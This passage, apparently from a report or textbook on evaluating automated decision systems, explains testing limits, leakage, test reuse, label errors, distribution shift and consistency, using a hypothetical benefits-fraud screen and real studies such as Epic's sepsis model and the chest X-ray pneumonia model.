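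The site Driverless Future objects that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The objection is correct, and is another example of the clustering problem. Using the site's count of 32,166 fatal crashes instead of 35,091 deaths lowers human drivers' failure rate by about 8%, which raises the distance needed by about 9%. Kalra and Paddock call their own figures optimistic. They treated the human rate as fixed and known, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

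Each of these calculations needs a denominator. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, note that the crash reports US regulators collect from operators do not adjust for miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are just as safe. They contrast this with a study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 42 per 100 million miles, nearly 40 times the human rate. Waymo has driven much further since. A benefits agency that knows of three wrongly stopped payments is in a weaker position than Waymo, because it doesn't know how many others went unreported.

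Engineers met this limit long before self-driving cars. Aircraft controls and other life-critical systems may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that testers running 10,000 copies of such a system at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend held, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

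Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives an input only once a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Decision software can also run quickly, scoring a million old claims overnight, but someone has to establish the right answer for each claim, which may take an investigator days. The supply of independent claims is also limited.

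### What other evidence can add

Bayesian statistics combines a test's results with what people knew beforehand. Suppose testers start with no information and treat every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n cases without an error, the probability that the next n will also be error-free is (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1), or just over one half. After a year without a failure, the odds of another failure-free year are therefore roughly even, and any greater confidence must come from other evidence.

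The record of an earlier version could add evidence about a new version's error rate. If the earlier version handled 2,700 cases without an error and the new one has handled 300 without an error, the combined record supports an upper bound of about 0.1% on the error rate, compared with 1% for the new version alone. This assumes that the new version fails no more often than the old one. Retraining can change a model's output on any case, so a cautious tester might give the old cases less weight. Counting each as a tenth of a new case gives a bound of about 0.5%, but the test data don't determine the right weight.

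Stress tests concentrate on the cases where failure is most likely or would do most harm. The National Academies describe an approach in which engineers divide a system's working conditions into scenarios and set stricter targets for the dangerous ones. This can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a severe failure can happen only in a situation that makes up 1% of cases. If 3,000 tests of that situation produce no failures, they show that the failure rate is below 0.1% within it and below 0.001% overall. Showing the same overall rate with ordinary cases would take 300,000 of them without a failure.

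Whether a stress test can find faults with fewer cases depends on engineers knowing where failures can happen, and on the constructed cases being as hard as real ones. Engineers can look for unexpected weaknesses by changing details that should make no difference, such as the background of an image. The National Academies mention a model for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the picture. But a stress test is much better at finding faults than at proving there are none because, the National Academies conclude, engineers cannot check before deployment whether their test cases cover all the ways new cases will differ.

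The remaining option is to learn from limited use. The benefits agency could first let the screen score claims without anyone acting on the scores, then use it to send letters, and only later let staff rely on it for anything more serious. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with rules that regulators review on a fixed schedule as evidence comes in. Staged use limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt, but it works only if errors come to light quickly and the agency is prepared to stop. A wrongly lost payment is harder to notice than a car crash, because the claimant may never appeal.

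### Leakage

The arithmetic so far assumes no leakage, such as from the field that clerks fill in only after an investigation begins. Leakage also occurs when a random split puts some of a claimant's files in the training data and the rest in the test data, which lets the model score well by recognising the claimant.

Leakage is common even in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) found that it affected 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. One review on the list found pitfalls in 156 of 171 law papers. The list collects studies that found errors, so it does not show what share of all research is affected. A prominent oncology paper in *Nature* had over 600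 citations before anyone discovered its leakage, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined four papers reporting that complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older method. In one, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together, so each set contained information from the other. Another used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better in any of the four cases. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Similarly, an agency buying a fraud screen could not find such errors by reading a vendor's test report. It would need to inspect the code and data or run its own test on new claims.

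### Using the same test twice

A test set also becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a team tests 100 models on the same 1,000 cases. Each model has a true accuracy of 90%, and its errors are unrelated to the others'. By luck alone, the highest score will be about 92.4%. The standard 95% interval around that score runs from 90.8% to 94.0%, which excludes the true accuracy of 90%. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that developers who reuse a test set in this way may need a larger one to get a reliable result.

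Selective reporting similarly weakens the evidence from an error-free test. A system with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 cases. If the vendor runs 20 such tests, each on fresh cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be error-free.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the results is a less obvious form of reuse. Suppose a test contains 20 frauds and the agency sets the threshold just below the lowest score among them. The screen then catches all 20, so its measured sensitivity is 100%. But a new fraud is as likely as any of the 20 to have the lowest score of the 21, so the screen will miss about one in 21 new frauds, or 5%. The agency should choose the threshold on one set of claims and measure sensitivity on another.

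Language models add the risk of contamination, since their training data may include published test questions. Recent guidance deals with this mainly by hiding the questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by government institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, recommends keeping questions or answers private. It also recommends defining in advance what is being measured, using power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items, and documenting every change. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets.

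None of this is binding, and the network's document largely concerns general tests of capability. It builds on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft released for comment in January 2026. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, also recommends statistical methods for comparing models. These matter most when the differences are small. Suppose two models take the same 1,000 cases and score 90% and 88%. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the models disagree on only 40 cases and the higher-scoring one is right in 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.8 to 3.2 points.

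### When the answer key is wrong

Finally, the agency has to stop assuming that its labels are correct. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the screen's true sensitivity is 80% and its true false positive rate 10%. Suppose also that the investigators label 20% of the fraudulent claims as honest and 2% of the honest claims as fraudulent. The table shows how many claims the screen flags if its mistakes are unrelated to the investigators', and if it has learned to flag every honest claim they label as fraudulent.

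| Claims | Number | Flagged, unrelated mistakes | Flagged, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, labelled fraudulent | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Honest, labelled fraudulent | 190 | 19 | 190 |
| Fraudulent, labelled honest | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Honest, labelled honest | 9,310 | 931 | 760 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 |

If the screen's mistakes are unrelated to the investigators', it flags 339 of the 590 claims labelled fraudulent, so its measured sensitivity is 57%, far below the true 80%. The investigators mislabel only 2% of honest claims, but honest claims are so numerous that the mislabelled ones make up a third of the claims labelled fraudulent. If the screen instead repeats the investigators' false accusations, it flags 510 of the 590. Its measured sensitivity is then 86% and its measured false positive rate falls to 8.9%, so it looks better than it is.

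A larger test would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Label errors also make very low error rates impossible to demonstrate. If 2% of honest claims are mislabeled, a flawless screen will appear to make about 60 mistakes on 3,000 of them, so the rule of three, which requires zero observed errors, can't be used.

The agency can estimate how much wrong labels distort the measured error rates by having experienced investigators re-examine a random sample of claims, both flagged and unflagged, without seeing the screen's output or the original label. If the second investigators are much more accurate than the first, the agency can use their findings to correct the measured rates. The same applies when software does the marking, as it often does in tests of language models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check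 automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That sample has its own margin of error, and the checkers can be wrong too.

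## Do test results hold for other people, places and times?

The benefits agency's error rates have external validity if they also hold for next year's claims or for claims in another region. The main threat is distribution shift, which is a change between testing and use in either the cases a system receives or how those cases relate to outcomes.

### What can change between test and use

Let x stand for the recorded facts of a claim and y for whether it is fraudulent. The distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination, and there are two ways to break it down:

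p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y).

Here p(x) is the mix of claims, p(y | x) is the chance of fraud given the recorded facts, p(y) is the base rate of fraud, and p(x | y) describes what fraudulent and honest claims look like.

In a covariate shift, the mix of claims p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Suppose the screen flags 8% of honest employees and 28% of honest self-employed claimants, and one honest claimant in ten is self-employed. The overall false positive rate is then 10%. If the self-employed share rises to three in ten, the rate rises to 14%, although the screen treats each claim as before.

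In a base rate shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the base rate falls from 5% to 1%, then 10,000 claims include 100 frauds, of which the screen flags 80. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 honest claims. The positive predictive value is 80 out of 1,070, or about 7.5%, compared with 30% in the test. Staff who rely on the scores will also overestimate the risk. The odds of fraud have fallen from 1 to 19 to 1 to 99, and the odds at every score fall by the same factor of 5.2. A score of 0.30 that was calibrated at the old base rate now corresponds to a risk of about 7.6%.

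In a concept shift, the relation p(y | x) itself changes. Suppose a new law lets claimants earn small sums without declaring them. Files showing small undeclared earnings, which used to indicate fraud, no longer do, and the agency needs new labels to retrain the model.

Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. If publicity about the fraud screen deters clumsy cheats, fraud becomes rarer and the remaining cases are harder to catch, so the base rate and the screen's sensitivity both fall.

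### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, offered its customers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

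Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The measure covers all possible thresholds and does not directly depend on the base rate.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a popular sepsis prediction tool. External validation tests a model on data from outside the places or periods that supplied its training data. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's health system in 2018 and 2019. The tool's AUROC was 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

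Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The 843 cases it caught made up 12% of the stays with alerts, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they re-examined patients at every alert to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 examinations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors had recognised many of the cases themselves, and the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

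Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, that each hospital needs to tune the threshold to its own staff, and that those 183 patients were the kind the model was meant to find. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC.

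The move to Michigan may explain only part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures, because the researchers also changed the reference standard. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to official definitions and excluded scores made after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis.

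University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults in the same health system, in which the model's performance depended heavily on which scores were counted. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. They suspect that the model was picking up doctors' suspicions from the records of tests and treatments.

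### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals tune on their own patients' records, so the 2021 results don't show how well it performs. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The table gives the new version's results at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each health system.

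| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original everywhere. The original's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also relies less on doctors' suspicions, since its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

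The last two columns show the effect of the base rate. MetroHealth had the best specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and the same error rates as before, its positive predictive value would have been about 50%.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis before the model could score them reliably, which it cannot do in their first hour without a blood count. The researchers left these patients out on Epic's advice. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the sensitivity there was about 42%.

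### Cues that give away the hospital

Blood culture orders are an example of a shortcut, a cue that goes along with the right answer in the data but is not what the model is supposed to detect. Shortcuts can be much harder to spot in images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

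The AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure was higher because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of NIH's. A model could therefore rank most pairs of patients correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

The researchers then trained a separate model to identify which hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the X-ray to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

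To check that models use such clues, Zech and colleagues built training samples that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana, so an ordinary holdout test would have favoured the model that generalised worse.

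Performance does not always fall at a new site. It was clearly worse at outside hospitals than at home hospitals in three of the study's five main comparisons. The other two showed no clear drop, but both used the Indiana data, which included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

A random split into training and test data cannot expose a shortcut because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, the same cue can end up in both sets. Testing at another hospital can expose it, unless the cue is present there too. For example, doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model might learn to look for the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model could miss patients who have not yet been treated, the ones who most need a diagnosis. To catch this kind of shortcut, testers have to give the model only the information available when it would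 be used, as the Michigan researchers did with blood cultures.

### Models that tie on the test

In the pneumonia study, using the shortcut improved the model's results on the training data. Models can also come to depend on a shortcut by accident. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases. These models may behave differently on other cases. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (a number that determines the model's starting values), can affect which model the developers get.

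Researchers trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The models used three designs, each trained with five random seeds. On ordinary test data they scored similarly, from 34.6 to 36.6 on a scale that combines precision and sensitivity.

The researchers then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Both details largely reflect hospital routine rather than the state of a patient's kidneys. The models' scores fell and varied more from one model to another. In two models that differed only in their random seed, the changes reversed many decisions, mostly for different patients in each model. A model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so that information was not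 needed to achieve the same score.

The same happened with language models of the time. The models in one set rated the similarity of sentences about equally well, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

A test result therefore belongs to the particular trained model, not to the method that produced it. If a vendor retrains a fraud screen on newer claims, the old stress tests say little about the new version, even if its accuracy is the same. (For medical devices, regulators have their own rules on updates.)

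### Checks before anyone relies on the output

The simplest improvement on a random split is to train on older cases and test on later ones. The agency could train its screen on claims up to 2024 and test it on claims from 2025. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) describe a model for recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year later than the first, but the two periods overlapped, so time may not be the only reason for the drop. Testing on later data cannot reveal problems that only appear in other places.

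To check whether results hold in other places, testers can leave whole regions or hospitals out of the training data and test the model on them. This is the best way to find site-specific cues, such as the metal tokens in Mount Sinai's X-rays. It requires data from several organisations that define the outcome in the same way, and it measures performance only at the sites tested, which may differ from performance at the next customer's site.

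Local validation means testing the finished model on an organisation's own records before the organisation starts using it. This lets a hospital measure its own base rate, choose a threshold and estimate how many alerts its staff will have to handle. But past records may include entries that staff added or corrected later, which the model would not have in live use.

Silent running avoids that problem. The model scores live cases alongside existing practice, but nobody sees the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran Epic's revised sepsis model this way for five and a half months in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). They had trained it on the group's patients from early 2023, and it scored 198,494 encounters during the silent run.

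The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training, but 0.85 and 0.94 under two other established definitions. The patients and scores were the same each time, yet the AUROC varied almost as much as it did between the best and worst of the four health systems in the table. The AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours also varied within the hospital, from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where patients are harder to tell apart because most are already very ill.

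At a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of cases, but only 11% of its alerts would have been correct. The hospitals learned this before any nurse had to answer an alert. Nobody saw the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment or the recorded outcomes. This also means that silent running cannot show how staff would respond to alerts. Testing that requires a trial in which people use the system.

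The benefits agency has labels only for the claims it investigates, so during a silent run it would also have to investigate some claims at random to measure the screen's sensitivity.

### Monitoring after launch

Once the screen is in use, the agency can watch for shifts without waiting for outcomes. The share of claims that the screen flags is

false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × base rate,

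which was 13.5% in the test. If it drops to 10.7% and the error rates have not changed, the base rate must have fallen to 1%. But the error rates may have changed. If fraud falls to 1% while the false positive rate rises from 10% to 12.8%, the screen still flags 13.5% of claims. Nothing seems to have happened, although only 6% of the flags are now correct.

The agency needs outcomes to notice this, and they may come late. Hospitals can usually tell within days whether a patient had sepsis, so Dutta and colleagues could recalculate the AUROC for each week of their study. They found no drift. A lender may wait years to see who defaults. If the agency receives 10,000 claims a month and investigations take nine months, staff will have acted on about 12,000 flags before the first month's results are complete. Early results can also mislead, because the investigations that finish first are probably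 the easy ones.

Decisions based on the model can change the outcomes as well. Suppose a hospital's model flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If the alerts lead doctors to prevent half of those cases, the records will show 100 cases of sepsis and 900 apparent false alarms. The measured positive predictive value falls from 20% to 10% because the alerts helped doctors prevent sepsis. A new model trained on these records would underestimate the risk, as in the child welfare example.

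Alerts can also bias results in a model's favor. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which helps the patient meet the definition and makes the alert look correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but they were somewhat reassured because the overall sepsis rate stayed close to its earlier level at all four health systems and the new alerts replaced existing ones. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes how Duke University introduced a model called Sepsis Watch, identifies the same feedback as an unsolved problem for retraining.

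A hospital could learn what happens without alerts by withholding them for a small random group of patients, but it could hardly justify this if it believes the alerts save lives. The benefits agency can more easily keep investigating some claims at random. In its original test, about 1.2% of unflagged claims were fraudulent, so it would have to investigate about 865 unflagged claims to find ten missed frauds.

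The way an organisation records outcomes can also change. Lin and colleagues note that California has revised its reporting rules for self-driving cars, so comparisons across periods must allow for differences in what companies had to report. If the benefits agency hires more investigators, it will find more fraud even if neither the claimants nor the screen has changed.

### Does every site need its own test?

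Wong and colleagues conclude that any health system should validate the revised Epic model locally before adopting it, and say that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without local validation. Earlier results support this advice, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests of the original model. D'Amour and colleagues also say developers need to test medical models in the settings and populations where clinicians will use them.

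Other evidence suggests that a good model can still perform well in a different place, years later. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. Its developers had trained it on patients in North Carolina in 2014 and 2015, and the Ohio visits took place in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. Tuning a model to each site takes expertise, staff and computing power, so hospitals that lack these could still use a model that works without tuning.

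An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, shows that a high AUROC was not enough to decide how to use the model. When the researchers set each department's threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct, the model caught 76% of sepsis cases at one department and only 27% at another, which had the highest AUROC of the four. Valan and colleagues recommend a silent trial before a hospital chooses a threshold. Several of them work at Duke, and they used a definition of sepsis from earlier work on the model, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

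The number of sites limits what such studies can prove, as it did with the retinal photographs from 30 clinics. If a model works well at four randomly chosen hospitals, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of hospitals where it fails is 53%, because (1 − 0.53)⁴ is about 0.05. This is the same calculation as for a test without errors. The four Ohio departments are weaker evidence than four unrelated hospitals because they belong to one health system.

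Small hospitals see too few cases to meet a strict requirement for local validation. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points takes around 370 cases of sepsis. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so together they would need about 20 months. By then, Epic might have released another version of its sepsis model.

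A small hospital could reasonably rely on results from similar hospitals for the model's ability to rank patients, and check the rest itself. Running the model silently for a few weeks would be enough to find faults in the data feed and count the alerts, and nurses could review a sample of flagged patients. A region that wants to adopt the benefits agency's fraud screen can rely less on existing results. Its benefit rules and investigators may be different, so one region might label a claim fraudulent when the other would treat it as an honest mistake.

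## Would the same case get the same result twice?

If two regions label the same claim differently, a claimant's result depends on where she lives. Her result can also change within a single agency if staff rescore her file after rewording a question, updating the software or switching to another product that is just as accurate. Average error rates may not reveal this, because gains for some people and losses for others cancel out.

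### Five kinds of repetition

A test of consistency repeats a decision and changes at most one thing.

| What changes | What testers do | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Run one model several times on the same case | Test-retest agreement: how often two runs agree |
| An irrelevant detail | Reword, reformat or reorder the input | Flip rate: the share of cases whose result changes |
| The training data | Train many models on random resamples of the data | Self-consistency: the chance that two of these models agree about a case |
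| The version | Run the old and new versions on the same cases | Flip rate or Cohen's kappa |
| The choice of model | Search for models about as accurate as the best one | Ambiguity: the share of people whose result depends on the choice |

A conventional model like the fraud screen applies a fixed formula and should return the same score every time, so repeating an identical run reveals little about it. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Testers can remove most of this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that some variation remains even then, partly because servers process requests in batches of changing size, which affects how they round their sums.

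Some measures of consistency depend on the number of runs. Suppose a language model flags a certain claim in nine runs out of ten. Any two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, but there is a 41% chance that five runs will not all agree. A vendor who reports how many cases ever changed can therefore get a better figure by running fewer repeats. The share of pairs of runs that disagree avoids this problem because, on average, it is the same however many runs there are.

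### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the benefits agency runs two versions of its screen on the same 10,000 claims, and each version flags 1,350.

| | New version flags | New version does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 810 | 540 | 1,350 |
| Old version does not flag | 540 | 8,110 | 8,650 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The versions agree on 89.2% of claims, so the flip rate is 10.8%. But much of the agreement arises because both versions leave most claims alone. If each flagged 1,350 claims at random, they would still agree on 0.135² + 0.865², or 76.6%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

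κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.892 − 0.766) ÷ (1 − 0.766) = 0.54,

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The agency should also look at the first row of the table, because 40% of the people the old version flagged would escape under the new one.

Testers often measure the repeatability of scores with the intraclass correlation, which was also used to measure how alike photographs from one clinic are. Here each cluster is one person's repeated scores. The correlation is close to 1 when scores vary much less between runs for the same person than they do between people.

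### Running a language model again

Language models can grade very consistently. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam papers four times, with an intraclass correlation of 0.991. The average mark stayed between 15.09 and 15.18 out of 40. But in every run, its marks differed from the human graders' by about two points on average. A student who asked for a second run would probably get almost the same mark, whether or not the first one was right.

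Consistency can also depend on the quality of the input. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) tested three small models that estimated anxiety and depression scores from transcripts of speech. The most consistent model had an intraclass correlation of about 0.95 or higher throughout. The least consistent model's correlation for anxiety was 0.75 with accurate transcripts, but 0.36 when speech-recognition software got about 10% of the words wrong. A clinic that plans to use automatic transcripts should therefore measure consistency on those transcripts.

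Agents, which carry out a task in several steps using other software, can vary in what they do as well as in what they write. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran two small models five times on each of 50 simulated hospital tasks, with identical inputs each time. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order in at least one run for 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, a recorded value, a dose or the substance to be tested differed between runs. For 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave every run the same failing grade, so the score did not reflect the differences.

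That model passed only 18% of its runs, so an accuracy test alone would have ruled it out. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at every task in two sets, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated airline customer service. If a model succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This gives 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 for one that succeeds four times out of five. Average consistency was modest for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Neither set of tasks involved screening people, so consistency in hiring or diagnosis could differ.

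### Rewording and reordering

Rabanser and colleagues also gave the agents five paraphrases of each instruction. Many models did worse on the paraphrases, although most still performed well when the researchers simulated faults in the software the agents were using. An office that tests a model with one carefully written prompt may therefore overestimate how well the model will do when staff phrase requests in their own words.

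*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 resumes for 14 jobs, using six forms of decision. When a model compared two resumes, their order significantly affected which one it chose. Changing names to suggest a different race, ethnicity or caste had little or no effect. Numerical scores generally distinguished better from worse qualifications more clearly than pass-or-fail decisions did. An employer could avoid the order problem by scoring applicants separately, or could run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons and leaves a tie whenever the answers conflict.

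A model that is good at identifying the stronger applicant can still give different results when the same applicant's resume is presented differently. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote several resumes for each fictional candidate, varying the wording, structure and polish but not the evidence of competence. They tested six set-ups of openly available models and found a clear disconnect between validity and stability. Using the prompt format the developers intended made several models more valid but did not remove the instability.

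### Equally accurate models, different people

Two models that are each 90% accurate on a yes-or-no decision can disagree about up to 20% of people. They disagree about a person only when one is right and the other is wrong. If both are wrong about the same people, they never disagree, but if each is wrong about a different 10%, they disagree about the full 20%.

Two screens can make different mistakes even when their average error rates match exactly. If each missed 100 frauds and falsely flagged 950 claimants, as in the agency's original test, they would have the same sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Yet they could flag entirely different honest claimants, 1,900 in all. In practice, models trained on the same data share many mistakes. Under certain calibration conditions, independently trained models disagree about as often as they err, a result known as the generalization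 disagreement equality. Two 90% accurate models would then disagree about roughly 10% of people.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) says a problem has "predictive multiplicity" when several models are almost equally accurate but make conflicting predictions. The paper takes the most accurate model of a given type, with error rate e, and compares it with every model of that type whose error rate is at most e + ε. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one of these models contradicts the best one. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched from the best model to one of the others. Discrepancy can never exceed 2e + ε, so this limit is lower when the best model is more accurate.

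The researchers measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight datasets about reoffending, using simple models that add up weighted facts such as age and prior offences. With ε set at one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On data about defendants scored by COMPAS, the pretrial risk tool, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17% for predictions of rearrest. These are worst cases, because the method searches for models that disagree. When the researchers instead varied the settings of a standard fitting method, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. But varying the settings finds only some of the possible models, so a low figure does not show that conflicts are rare.

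Two models can also make all the same yes-or-no predictions but give the same person very different risk scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one model puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other puts it at 40%. If the benefits agency applied its 20% threshold to those scores, only the second model would flag that person.

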